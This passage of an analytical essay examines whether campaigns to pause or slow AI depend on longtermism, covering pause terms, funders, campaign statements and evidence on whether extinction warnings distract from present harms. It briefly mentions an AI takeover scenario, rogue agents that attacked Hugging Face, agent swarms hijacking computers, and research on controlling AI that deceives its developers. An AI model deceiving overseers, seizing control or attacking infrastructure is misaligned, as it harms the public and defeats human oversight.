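If AI successors have no welfare, a is zero and the cut is worth 10¹⁴ lives. If a is 0.9, the cut is still worth 10¹³. But if the AI future would be slightly better, so that a is 1.1, preventing the takeover would be a loss of 10¹³ lives. A vast future makes it extremely important whether a is above or below 1, but its size is not evidence for either.

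Longtermists could reply that machines will not be conscious. Some of their largest estimates of future lives, such as Bostrom's 10³⁸, count digital minds, so anyone who replies this way must also give up those estimates. They could also say that machines that seized power would probably pursue something unrelated to welfare, like the paperclips in Bostrom's example, while humans care about happiness at least somewhat. That seems plausible, but there is little evidence about what such machines would want, and humans might also treat digital minds badly.

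A better reply is that, on the total view, waiting loses little value and replacing humanity can't be undone. A total utilitarian who doesn't know whether a is above or below 1 should want time to study machine consciousness before taking the risk. This argument supports delay only while the research is making progress.

Most people would object that killing eight billion people is monstrous whatever comes afterwards. This is an excellent reason to prevent a takeover. But it concerns the people alive now, so anyone who relies on it alone also has to consider what those people lose by waiting. Ord's and Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue avoid this problem because they don't depend on adding up welfare.

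### How long a pause each view supports

The table shows which kinds of restraint each view supports, if the risk is well above a few per cent.

| View | Short pause before release | Pause until the system is safer | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people's years count, and success would end ageing | Yes, if safety improves quickly | Yes, while each year cuts a 20 per cent risk by at least 0.6 points | Only if the risk is extreme and not falling |
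| Only living people's years count, and success would add five years | Yes | Yes, often for longer | Yes, if the risk stays above 11 per cent |
| Living people also want humanity to continue | Yes | Yes, perhaps for a decade or more | Only if the risk stays high |
| Total view, and AI successors would have little welfare | Yes | Yes, while safety improves faster than other dangers build up | Rarely, because it gives up the largest possible futures |
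| Total view, and AI successors might do as well as humans | Yes, to study the question | Yes, while that research makes progress | No |

All five views support a pause that ends when the system is safer, although they differ on how safe it must be. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they improve it. On average, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. Few voters would call a one-in-five chance of extinction safe, so a law that made release depend on testing would have to specify an acceptable level of risk.

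An indefinite ban is harder to defend on the total view than its association with longtermism suggests. For someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on superintelligence, a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date, but according to Bostrom even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

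Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways any pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving during it, AI could advance abruptly once the pause ends. Governments might exempt their military projects, or build an enforcement system that turns authoritarian. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

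Supporters of a pause may also disagree about its terms. Someone who counts only living people has good reason to want an expiry date that can be extended only if legislators vote to do so. If a pause ran 30 years too long, about a fifth of the people now alive would die in that time, even at today's death rate. A longtermist would worry more about a pause that ended on schedule before the system was safe.

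## What campaigns for restraint say, and who pays for them

Longtermists and people who consider only those alive now would want different terms in a law on AI, so it matters which group is campaigning for one. Bender, Gebru and Torres think most of the campaigners are longtermists. The campaigns' own documents are the obvious place to check, although they contain only what campaigners chose to tell the public.

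### The demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter Gebru and Bender attacked, asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, does not ask for a pause. Its single sentence, whose signatories included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

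Later campaigners asked for more. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an open-ended international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Singal says became a bestseller. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". PauseAI US lobbies members of Congress for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to continue, as its director, Holly Elmore, discusses with Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. ControlAI, a London campaign group, published a plan in 2024 to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

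People inside the AI companies have asked for less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. After that, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

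| Date | Who | Demand | Whose welfare they name | Unborn generations | Sum over future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause of at least six months beyond GPT-4 | Workers, the public, humanity | Not named | None |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Humanity, by implication | Not named | None |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Open-ended worldwide ban | Everyone on Earth | Not in the central claim | None in the central claim |
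| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Workers, citizens, nations, humanity | Not named | None |
| 2026 | PauseAI US | Treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe | Everyone exposed to the risk | Not in its main message | None in its main message |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing AI down | "Society at large" | Not named | None |
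| September 2026 | Amodei | Evaluators, then limits on the pace | Patients, workers, the public | Not in his opening case | None in his opening case |

### What the texts appeal to

None of these campaigners publicly argues for restraint by multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future lives. In the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether machines should spread propaganda, take all the jobs and eventually replace humans. The letter's closest reference to later generations was a hope that humanity would enjoy "a flourishing future".

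The letter's footnotes fit the critics' account badly. To show that AI poses profound risks, the institute cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots", the paper by the researchers who denounced the letter a few days later. The institute's examples of technologies that society has already paused because of their potentially catastrophic effects included eugenics and the genetic modification of human embryos, which a committed transhumanist would be unlikely to list.

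The 2023 statement on extinction doesn't say why extinction would be bad, so someone can sign it because eight billion people would die or because 10¹⁶ future people would never live. But a strong longtermist would hardly put extinction "alongside" nuclear war, since humanity would probably recover from most nuclear wars. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and argued that governments should also prepare for a threat to human existence. He compared that threat to Covid-19, which few people had worried about in advance.

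The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists dangers that start with people losing their economic role and their freedom and end with extinction. The Future of Life Institute counted Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They are unlikely to share a view on population ethics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

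One letter comes closer to longtermism. In February 2024 the institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked governments for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute's website shows 2,672 signatures for that letter and 134,015 for the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The difference may be due more to publicity than to philosophy, but it gives campaigners little reason to talk about the distant future. In March 2026 the institute published a declaration that focused instead on companies that replace people and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and her co-authors had made much the same complaint about power in 2023.

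Amodei opens with dangers much nearer than the next century. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His father's death is an argument for developing AI quickly to help people alive now, and it helps explain why he wants to slow development rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

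Some legislators have made similar arguments. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to coordinate on slowing down. They feared for digital infrastructure and the essential systems that depend on it.

### Who pays

Longtermism is easier to find among the funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts its giving at about $7 billion since 2014, most of it from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, which led it to fund AI safety years before most donors. It once listed some grants under the heading "longtermism", which it later changed to "global catastrophic risks".

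Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, now justifies the work without mentioning future generations. He told Semafor that guardrails are "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly, and that the laboratories shouldn't regulate themselves. Berger joined to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the focus on AI. A copy of the foundation's home page kept by the Longterm Wiki gives its mission as helping others as much as it can with the resources it has. Both longtermists and people who buy malaria nets could describe their aims that way, and the foundation pays for both kinds of work.

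Much of the foundation's AI money goes to research rather than campaigns for a pause. The $36 million in TNW's headline went to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their developers. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But the foundation has also supported the Center for AI Safety, so longtermist money helped pay for at least one of the main campaign documents.

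The Future of Life Institute has other backers. Fortune (2023) names the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as its co-founders. Tallinn has paid for research on existential risk for well over a decade, and he was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops AI. Most of the institute's wealth comes from a large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Both donors worry about human extinction, but that worry doesn't require accepting the argument from the number of future people.

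PauseAI US is the group most independent of Coefficient Giving. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, an appeal to effective altruists, its staff said that Open Philanthropy would not fund them "for political reasons" and that they had no big funders. One donor gave $90,000 through a crowdfunding site, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant in its own *PauseAI US* (2026). The grant would cover about 45 per cent of the $440,000 budget Elmore had projected for the year.

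The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work for the AI companies. Many own shares in them and could lose money from a slowdown. They could also gain from one that protected the leading companies, and Amodei openly says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers wouldn't lose their commercial position. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market flotation, but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value.

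The funders of these campaigns may soon change. Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The estimate builds on one by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away 10 per cent of that a year would come to $37 billion. Critics would then have a stronger objection than longtermism, because the people funding scrutiny of AI companies would be getting their money from those companies' shares.

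In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the public has to understand the rationalist community before it can judge warnings about AI, because rationalists staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the foundations. Those connections are real, but people who play down the risk have interests too. Singal points out that Jensen Huang, whom some commentators treat as a calm outsider, runs Nvidia and has more reason than almost anyone to want the public to stay relaxed about AI.

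### What moves campaigners

Evidence about campaigners' motives is thin and mostly informal. A survey asking a representative sample why they want restraint would help. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day the statement came out. Of the 1,134 signatories, only 70 (about 6 per cent) had left a public comment, and 267 had signed anonymously.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces comments from about eight of the letter's signatories. None argues from the number of people who might live in the future. Micah Carroll of OpenAI fears efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment will fall behind as new models appear every couple of weeks. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, says people must coordinate "to survive". A Google DeepMind employee says researchers can test whether an AI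 system behaves well now, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

One comment does resemble the vision that Gebru and Torres describe. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy hopes that people will share a galaxy with many superintelligences. But this hope makes viemccoy want a shorter pause, and viemccoy promises to fight a permanent one. A sympathetic blogger picked these few comments, and the people who wrote them knew the public would read them. The comments suggest that some signatories hope for a posthuman future, but they don't show how common that hope is.

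Recent events seem to have moved some people more than philosophy did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, who had long wanted AI to advance quickly, called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and then said that developers might have to slow down so that society could adapt. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If longtermism had been his main reason for slowing down, it would have applied equally then, but he could still have thought the extra time would be wasted.

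### Elmore and effective altruism

Holly Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, and she says that pursuing PauseAI forced her to quit her job. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore (2025) tells her former community that PauseAI "is not an EA organization" but a grassroots coalition of people who want a pause, whatever their reasons.

Holly Elmore's main complaint is that effective altruists have become too close to the AI companies. She says they want jobs at AI laboratories and dismiss a pause because supporting one would lose them access. She claims that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not considering a pause, and that it was really serving Anthropic's interests. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that she called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" when he left the foundation for Anthropic in November 2025.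 In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, from June 2025, she says effective altruists see themselves as a technocratic elite and are disappointed that the public might be won over.

Several effective altruists answered Elmore. One thought the disagreement came from ordinary differences of opinion about how likely catastrophe is, how much safety work people can do inside a laboratory, and whether a mass movement would succeed. Another pointed out that PauseAI US had done very well in the community's vote on where to donate, only just missing the money, and that many of her posts were popular. Elmore accepts that younger and less involved members often like the idea of a pause, but her criticism is aimed at the people who control the jobs and grants.

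In *You can just leave EA*, she dates the change to around 2017, when the movement began recruiting for a few careers and, at about the same time, turned to longtermism. She links the two only by date. Her account is one-sided, but it counts against treating longtermism and campaigns for restraint as the same thing. The main funder associated with longtermism refused to support her campaign, while people from its circle went to work at a company that builds frontier AI.

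Elmore came to PauseAI through effective altruism, so effective altruist ideas are part of her campaign's history, but the reasons she gives now are different. She told Shapira that she puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent and would find the risk intolerable even if disaster were unlikely. She also thinks elected governments should decide, and compares what some laboratory staff hope for to "a coup of everyone on Earth". In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington because PauseAI US now spends less time protesting outside company offices and more helping voters talk to their representatives.

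### Four things "rests on" can mean

Campaigners might state longtermism as their reason, or be moved by it without saying so. A donor might fund them because of it. Or their argument might depend on it, so that it fails if only living people count. Critics often give evidence for one of these and conclude that another is true.

| Group | States it | Is moved by it | Receives money because of it |
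|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Not in its main AI letters, though the 2024 letter comes close | Probably some of its founders and staff | Partly |
| Center for AI Safety | Not in its 2023 statement | Probably some of its staff | Partly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not in their central claim | Perhaps, but they expect everyone alive to die | Partly, in earlier years |
| PauseAI US | No | Little sign of it | Not directly, though the Future of Life Institute now funds it |
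| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | No | Some of them, perhaps | No, AI companies pay them |

The entries on motives are guesses based on people's backgrounds and public remarks. The funding column is more reliable for Coefficient Giving than for Tallinn or Buterin, whose reasons for giving may have little to do with population ethics.

Whether the argument for restraint needs longtermism depends more on what is demanded than on which group demands it. The case for making extinction risk from AI a priority alongside pandemics, or for preparing the means to slow AI development, requires only a modest risk to people now alive. Even the case for an open-ended ban doesn't need longtermism if one thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

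Donors who could buy malaria nets may well need to give weight to future people before they would fund a campaign about AI instead. So the critics are probably right that longtermism helped bring money to AI-risk advocacy, and that without it the campaigns would have been smaller or started later.

### Whether campaigners hide their reasons

Campaigners may seem to be hiding something if their funders are longtermists and their leaflets don't mention this. There is some evidence of reticence. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* cites a Wired interview in which Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term" and said she was no expert on it. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Berger told Semafor that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage".

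In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda says publicly that he is still an effective altruist and not merely "EA adjacent", a phrase some people use to distance themselves from the movement. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier", but he doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, so you can't tell why someone wants restraint just from knowing that they belong to the movement.

The best evidence that campaigners choose their words to hide something concerns extinction. "Pacing the Frontier" warns that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but never mentions extinction. It asks for time to address "emerging risks". Soares complained that readers would take this phrase to mean AI agents breaking into companies, while many signatories meant machines that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and he approved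 because it allowed people with different fears to sign. A reader could reasonably feel misled, but the wording plays down the chance that everyone alive will be killed, which is the reason for restraint that depends least on longtermism.

Campaigners can also reply that a sound argument may have several grounds. Suppose a woman opposes a coal plant mainly because of its effect on the climate in 2200. If she tells her neighbours that the smoke will give their children asthma, and it will, she hasn't deceived them. They can check the claim and oppose the plant for their own reasons. She would be dishonest only if she didn't believe the claim, or knew it was too weak to justify what she was asking for.

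The second condition could matter for AI. A longtermist would think much smaller gains in safety worth waiting for, so someone who wants a pause for the sake of future generations, but argues for it on behalf of people alive today, may want it to continue after it has stopped benefiting those people. Voters who agreed to the pause for their own safety could end up with a longer one than they expected.

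The *Statement on Superintelligence* partly guards against this, because public support is one of its conditions for ending the ban. But even if most people wanted the ban lifted, it would continue until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. PauseAI US wants a pause until it is safe to proceed, which leaves open who decides and how much risk is acceptable. If campaigners said how much risk they would accept and why, voters could check whether the public reasons for a pause support its length.

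## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Even if campaigners are open about their reasons, their warnings could do damage by drawing attention from the exploitation and concentrated power that Gebru and her co-authors criticized in 2023. This objection holds even if the campaigners aren't longtermists, since a warning about eight billion deaths takes up as much of a minister's time as one about the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives. Its strength depends partly on how likely extinction is. If the danger is real, some attention should shift to it, so critics have to show that the warnings get more attention than they deserve.

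### The steps of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but they state the argument fairly. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
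- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders propose laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from harms AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect attributed to talk of extinction exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also made more people worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy discussions, but tobacco and energy executives were too, even though they usually played risks down.

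Their evidence about what companies discuss is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive called the company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and that Google took the feature offline, but a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to legislators about distant dangers.

The second premise assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about extinction can make people more concerned about AI's other risks too, but they concede that it could distract from them somewhat. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, but someone worried about an AI takeover may think that is useless.

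The claim is easier to test in parts.

| Where attention could shift | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms | Their worry stays the same or grows |
| Press coverage | Coverage of present harms falls when coverage of extinction rises | The two rise together |
| Research money | A funder cuts grants on present harms to pay for work on extinction | The money comes from donors who would otherwise have funded something unrelated to AI |
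| Legislation | A bill on present harms loses its time or its sponsors to one on catastrophe | Legislators pass both |

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

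In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The values in the last column are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they believe an effect is real.

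| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
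| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nine of the ten changes are increases, although most are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is a fall in May in how serious people expected immediate harms to be, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Based on the June P value, the true change probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in May.

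Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if one of them is human extinction. Perhaps many participants didn't take the extinction question literally.

These results count strongly against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about people who see such stories in the newspaper every week for years. The main questions also let participants rate every harm as serious, without choosing between harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms and offered them a petition to sign, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings. The same team ran all three studies through the same recruitment site, so a replication by other researchers would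 help. The experiments also predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made catastrophe seem more likely to the public.

Hoes makes a weaker claim than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which campaign themes might move people to act on AI. According to a summary published by the Centre for Future Generations, the 1,063 respondents reacted most to risks to jobs and children and least to existential risk, in every demographic group. This is further evidence that warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw attention from present harms, at least among the public.

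### What newspapers cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned harms, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

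Rights issues received more than four times as much coverage as extinction. Environmental damage appeared in 1.86 per cent of articles, about a quarter as many as extinction, so critics who care most about AI's use of energy and water have better grounds for complaint.

These shares don't show whether one subject displaced another, because they combine almost three years of coverage. Testing that would require checking whether stories about present harms became rarer after the open letters of spring 2023. Even that could mislead, since ChatGPT increased coverage of everything to do with AI, and stories about present harms might have increased faster without the letters. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and in a test the model put about 15 per cent of harms in a plainly wrong category.

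Outlets at either political extreme reported more than centrist ones on most kinds of risk, so interest in one danger seems to accompany interest in others. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent) and the environment less (0.7 against 2.4 per cent), but politics explains that gap at least as well as distraction by extinction warnings does.

Counting articles can also hide whose harms they describe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles, and left-leaning ones in 24.9 per cent. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, or a Google model that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets described mortgage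 algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Gebru and Bender would presumably not consider the first kind of story a substitute for the second.

Some big paywalled newspapers also seem to emphasise AI's current effects over speculative futures. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports this pattern in a content analysis of three leading American dailies. Critics may have formed the opposite impression in early 2023, when British headlines about AI tended to focus on "impending dangers", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

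### Who makes the claim in debate

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme popular in the technology industry. In the current version, which covers episodes up to March 2026, the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is rare. It appears in one group of four arguments, by four speakers who were optimistic about existential risk, and in one other argument, by a pessimist.

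The models grouped the optimists' version with a complaint that Gebru and Bender don't make, that fear of doom holds back progress and leads to regulation that stops research. The four speakers may not all have made both points, but the grouping shows that "distraction" can be an argument for regulating AI less. Swoboda and colleagues give another example, Nick Clegg, who said as Meta's president of global affairs that current problems deserved people's full attention.

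Truong and colleagues also looked for the points where optimists and pessimists first disagree. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of these points concerned what causes what, and 26 per cent were forecasts. Only 11 per cent concerned what is good or bad, fewer than expected given how often speakers made such judgments. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The podcast guests probably aren't typical, since the programme mostly invites people from technology and science. If they are, refuting longtermism would change few minds about the danger, and so about how much attention it deserves.

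### Laws on both kinds of harm

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, directs the distraction charge at longtermism itself. It accuses longtermists of preferring to discuss extinction instead of regulating the systems that hospitals, employers and public bodies use, and of overlooking other threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to solve. Yet CEPS found no damage to the European Union's AI Act. The president of the European Commission had mentioned extinction in a speech in 2023, but the Act did not, and CEPS concluded that regulators "have not been swayed".

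CEPS was writing about a provisional agreement. The Act that the EU adopted later in 2024 regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing. The same Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

American laws also fit the claim badly. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said it might hold back innovation and overlooked smaller models that could be just as dangerous. If either concern lost out that year, it was catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and about two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots.

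President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as tests of powerful models. When Donald Trump rescinded it, he ended the provisions on present harms along with those on testing.

Neither CEPS nor Swoboda and colleagues name a bill on present harms that failed because legislators were focused on extinction risk. Such a case may exist, and that focus could also have weakened or delayed laws that did pass. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although the committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

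### Money, expert time and access to ministers

The claim is most plausible where someone has to choose, because a funder's budget and a minister's time are limited even if public concern is not. There is also much less evidence about these choices. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but that doesn't show how much they would have received without the extinction warnings.

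Whether work on extinction takes money from work on present harms probably depends on the funder. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for work on AI safety, it would be more likely to spend the money on pandemics or malaria nets than on DAIR, which studies AI's present harms. But a national research council with a fixed budget for AI, or a university with one post to fill, has to turn down other work to fund work on extinction. Grant records that include rejected applications would show how often that happens.

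Staff are limited too, at least in the short run. Suppose a regulator has 50 AI specialists, all working on present harms. If warnings of extinction lead it to move 20 of them to catastrophic risks, the number working on present harms falls by 40 per cent. If the warnings instead persuade the government to pay for 30 more specialists, 20 of them for catastrophic risks, the number working on present harms rises to 60, though their share of the staff falls to 75 per cent. Critics who cite only shares would see distraction in both cases.

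Experts are not fixated on extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. The survey measured the experts' concerns for that period, not how they spend their working hours.

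The critics' best evidence concerns access to policymakers. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by late 2023 people were discussing extinction from AI in the White House and Downing Street, and that the British government held an AI Safety Summit that November. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk but consider this normal, since climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss. In making this comparison, they concede that a summit has a limited agenda and that somebody decides what goes on it. Those who decide rarely include people who filter violent text for a model's developers or who live with AI-driven misinformation in Kenya.

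Even so, without the warnings of extinction from AI, ministers might have held no summit, in which case the summit took no attention from present harms. The British government publishes lists of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations. A researcher could count how often ministers met groups concerned with workers' rights or discrimination before and after March 2023, and compare that with their meetings with AI companies and safety campaigners.

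## What the charge does in politics and how campaigners can answer it

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors attacked longtermism because they wanted AI companies to answer for what they do now. But in September 2026, Trump administration officials used a similar attack to argue against regulating those companies.

### From a resignation to a slogan

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He called for a pause and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had drawn 170 million views by the time the right-wing blogger DataRepublican discussed it. Amodei published his essay on slowing down a few days later, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him.

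President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive on 14 September that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax. That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 16 September an account linked to the department posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur (2026) in *P(doom)*, a column in a student newspaper.

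Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". In February, Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human control. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks this refusal may be why the administration singled the company out.

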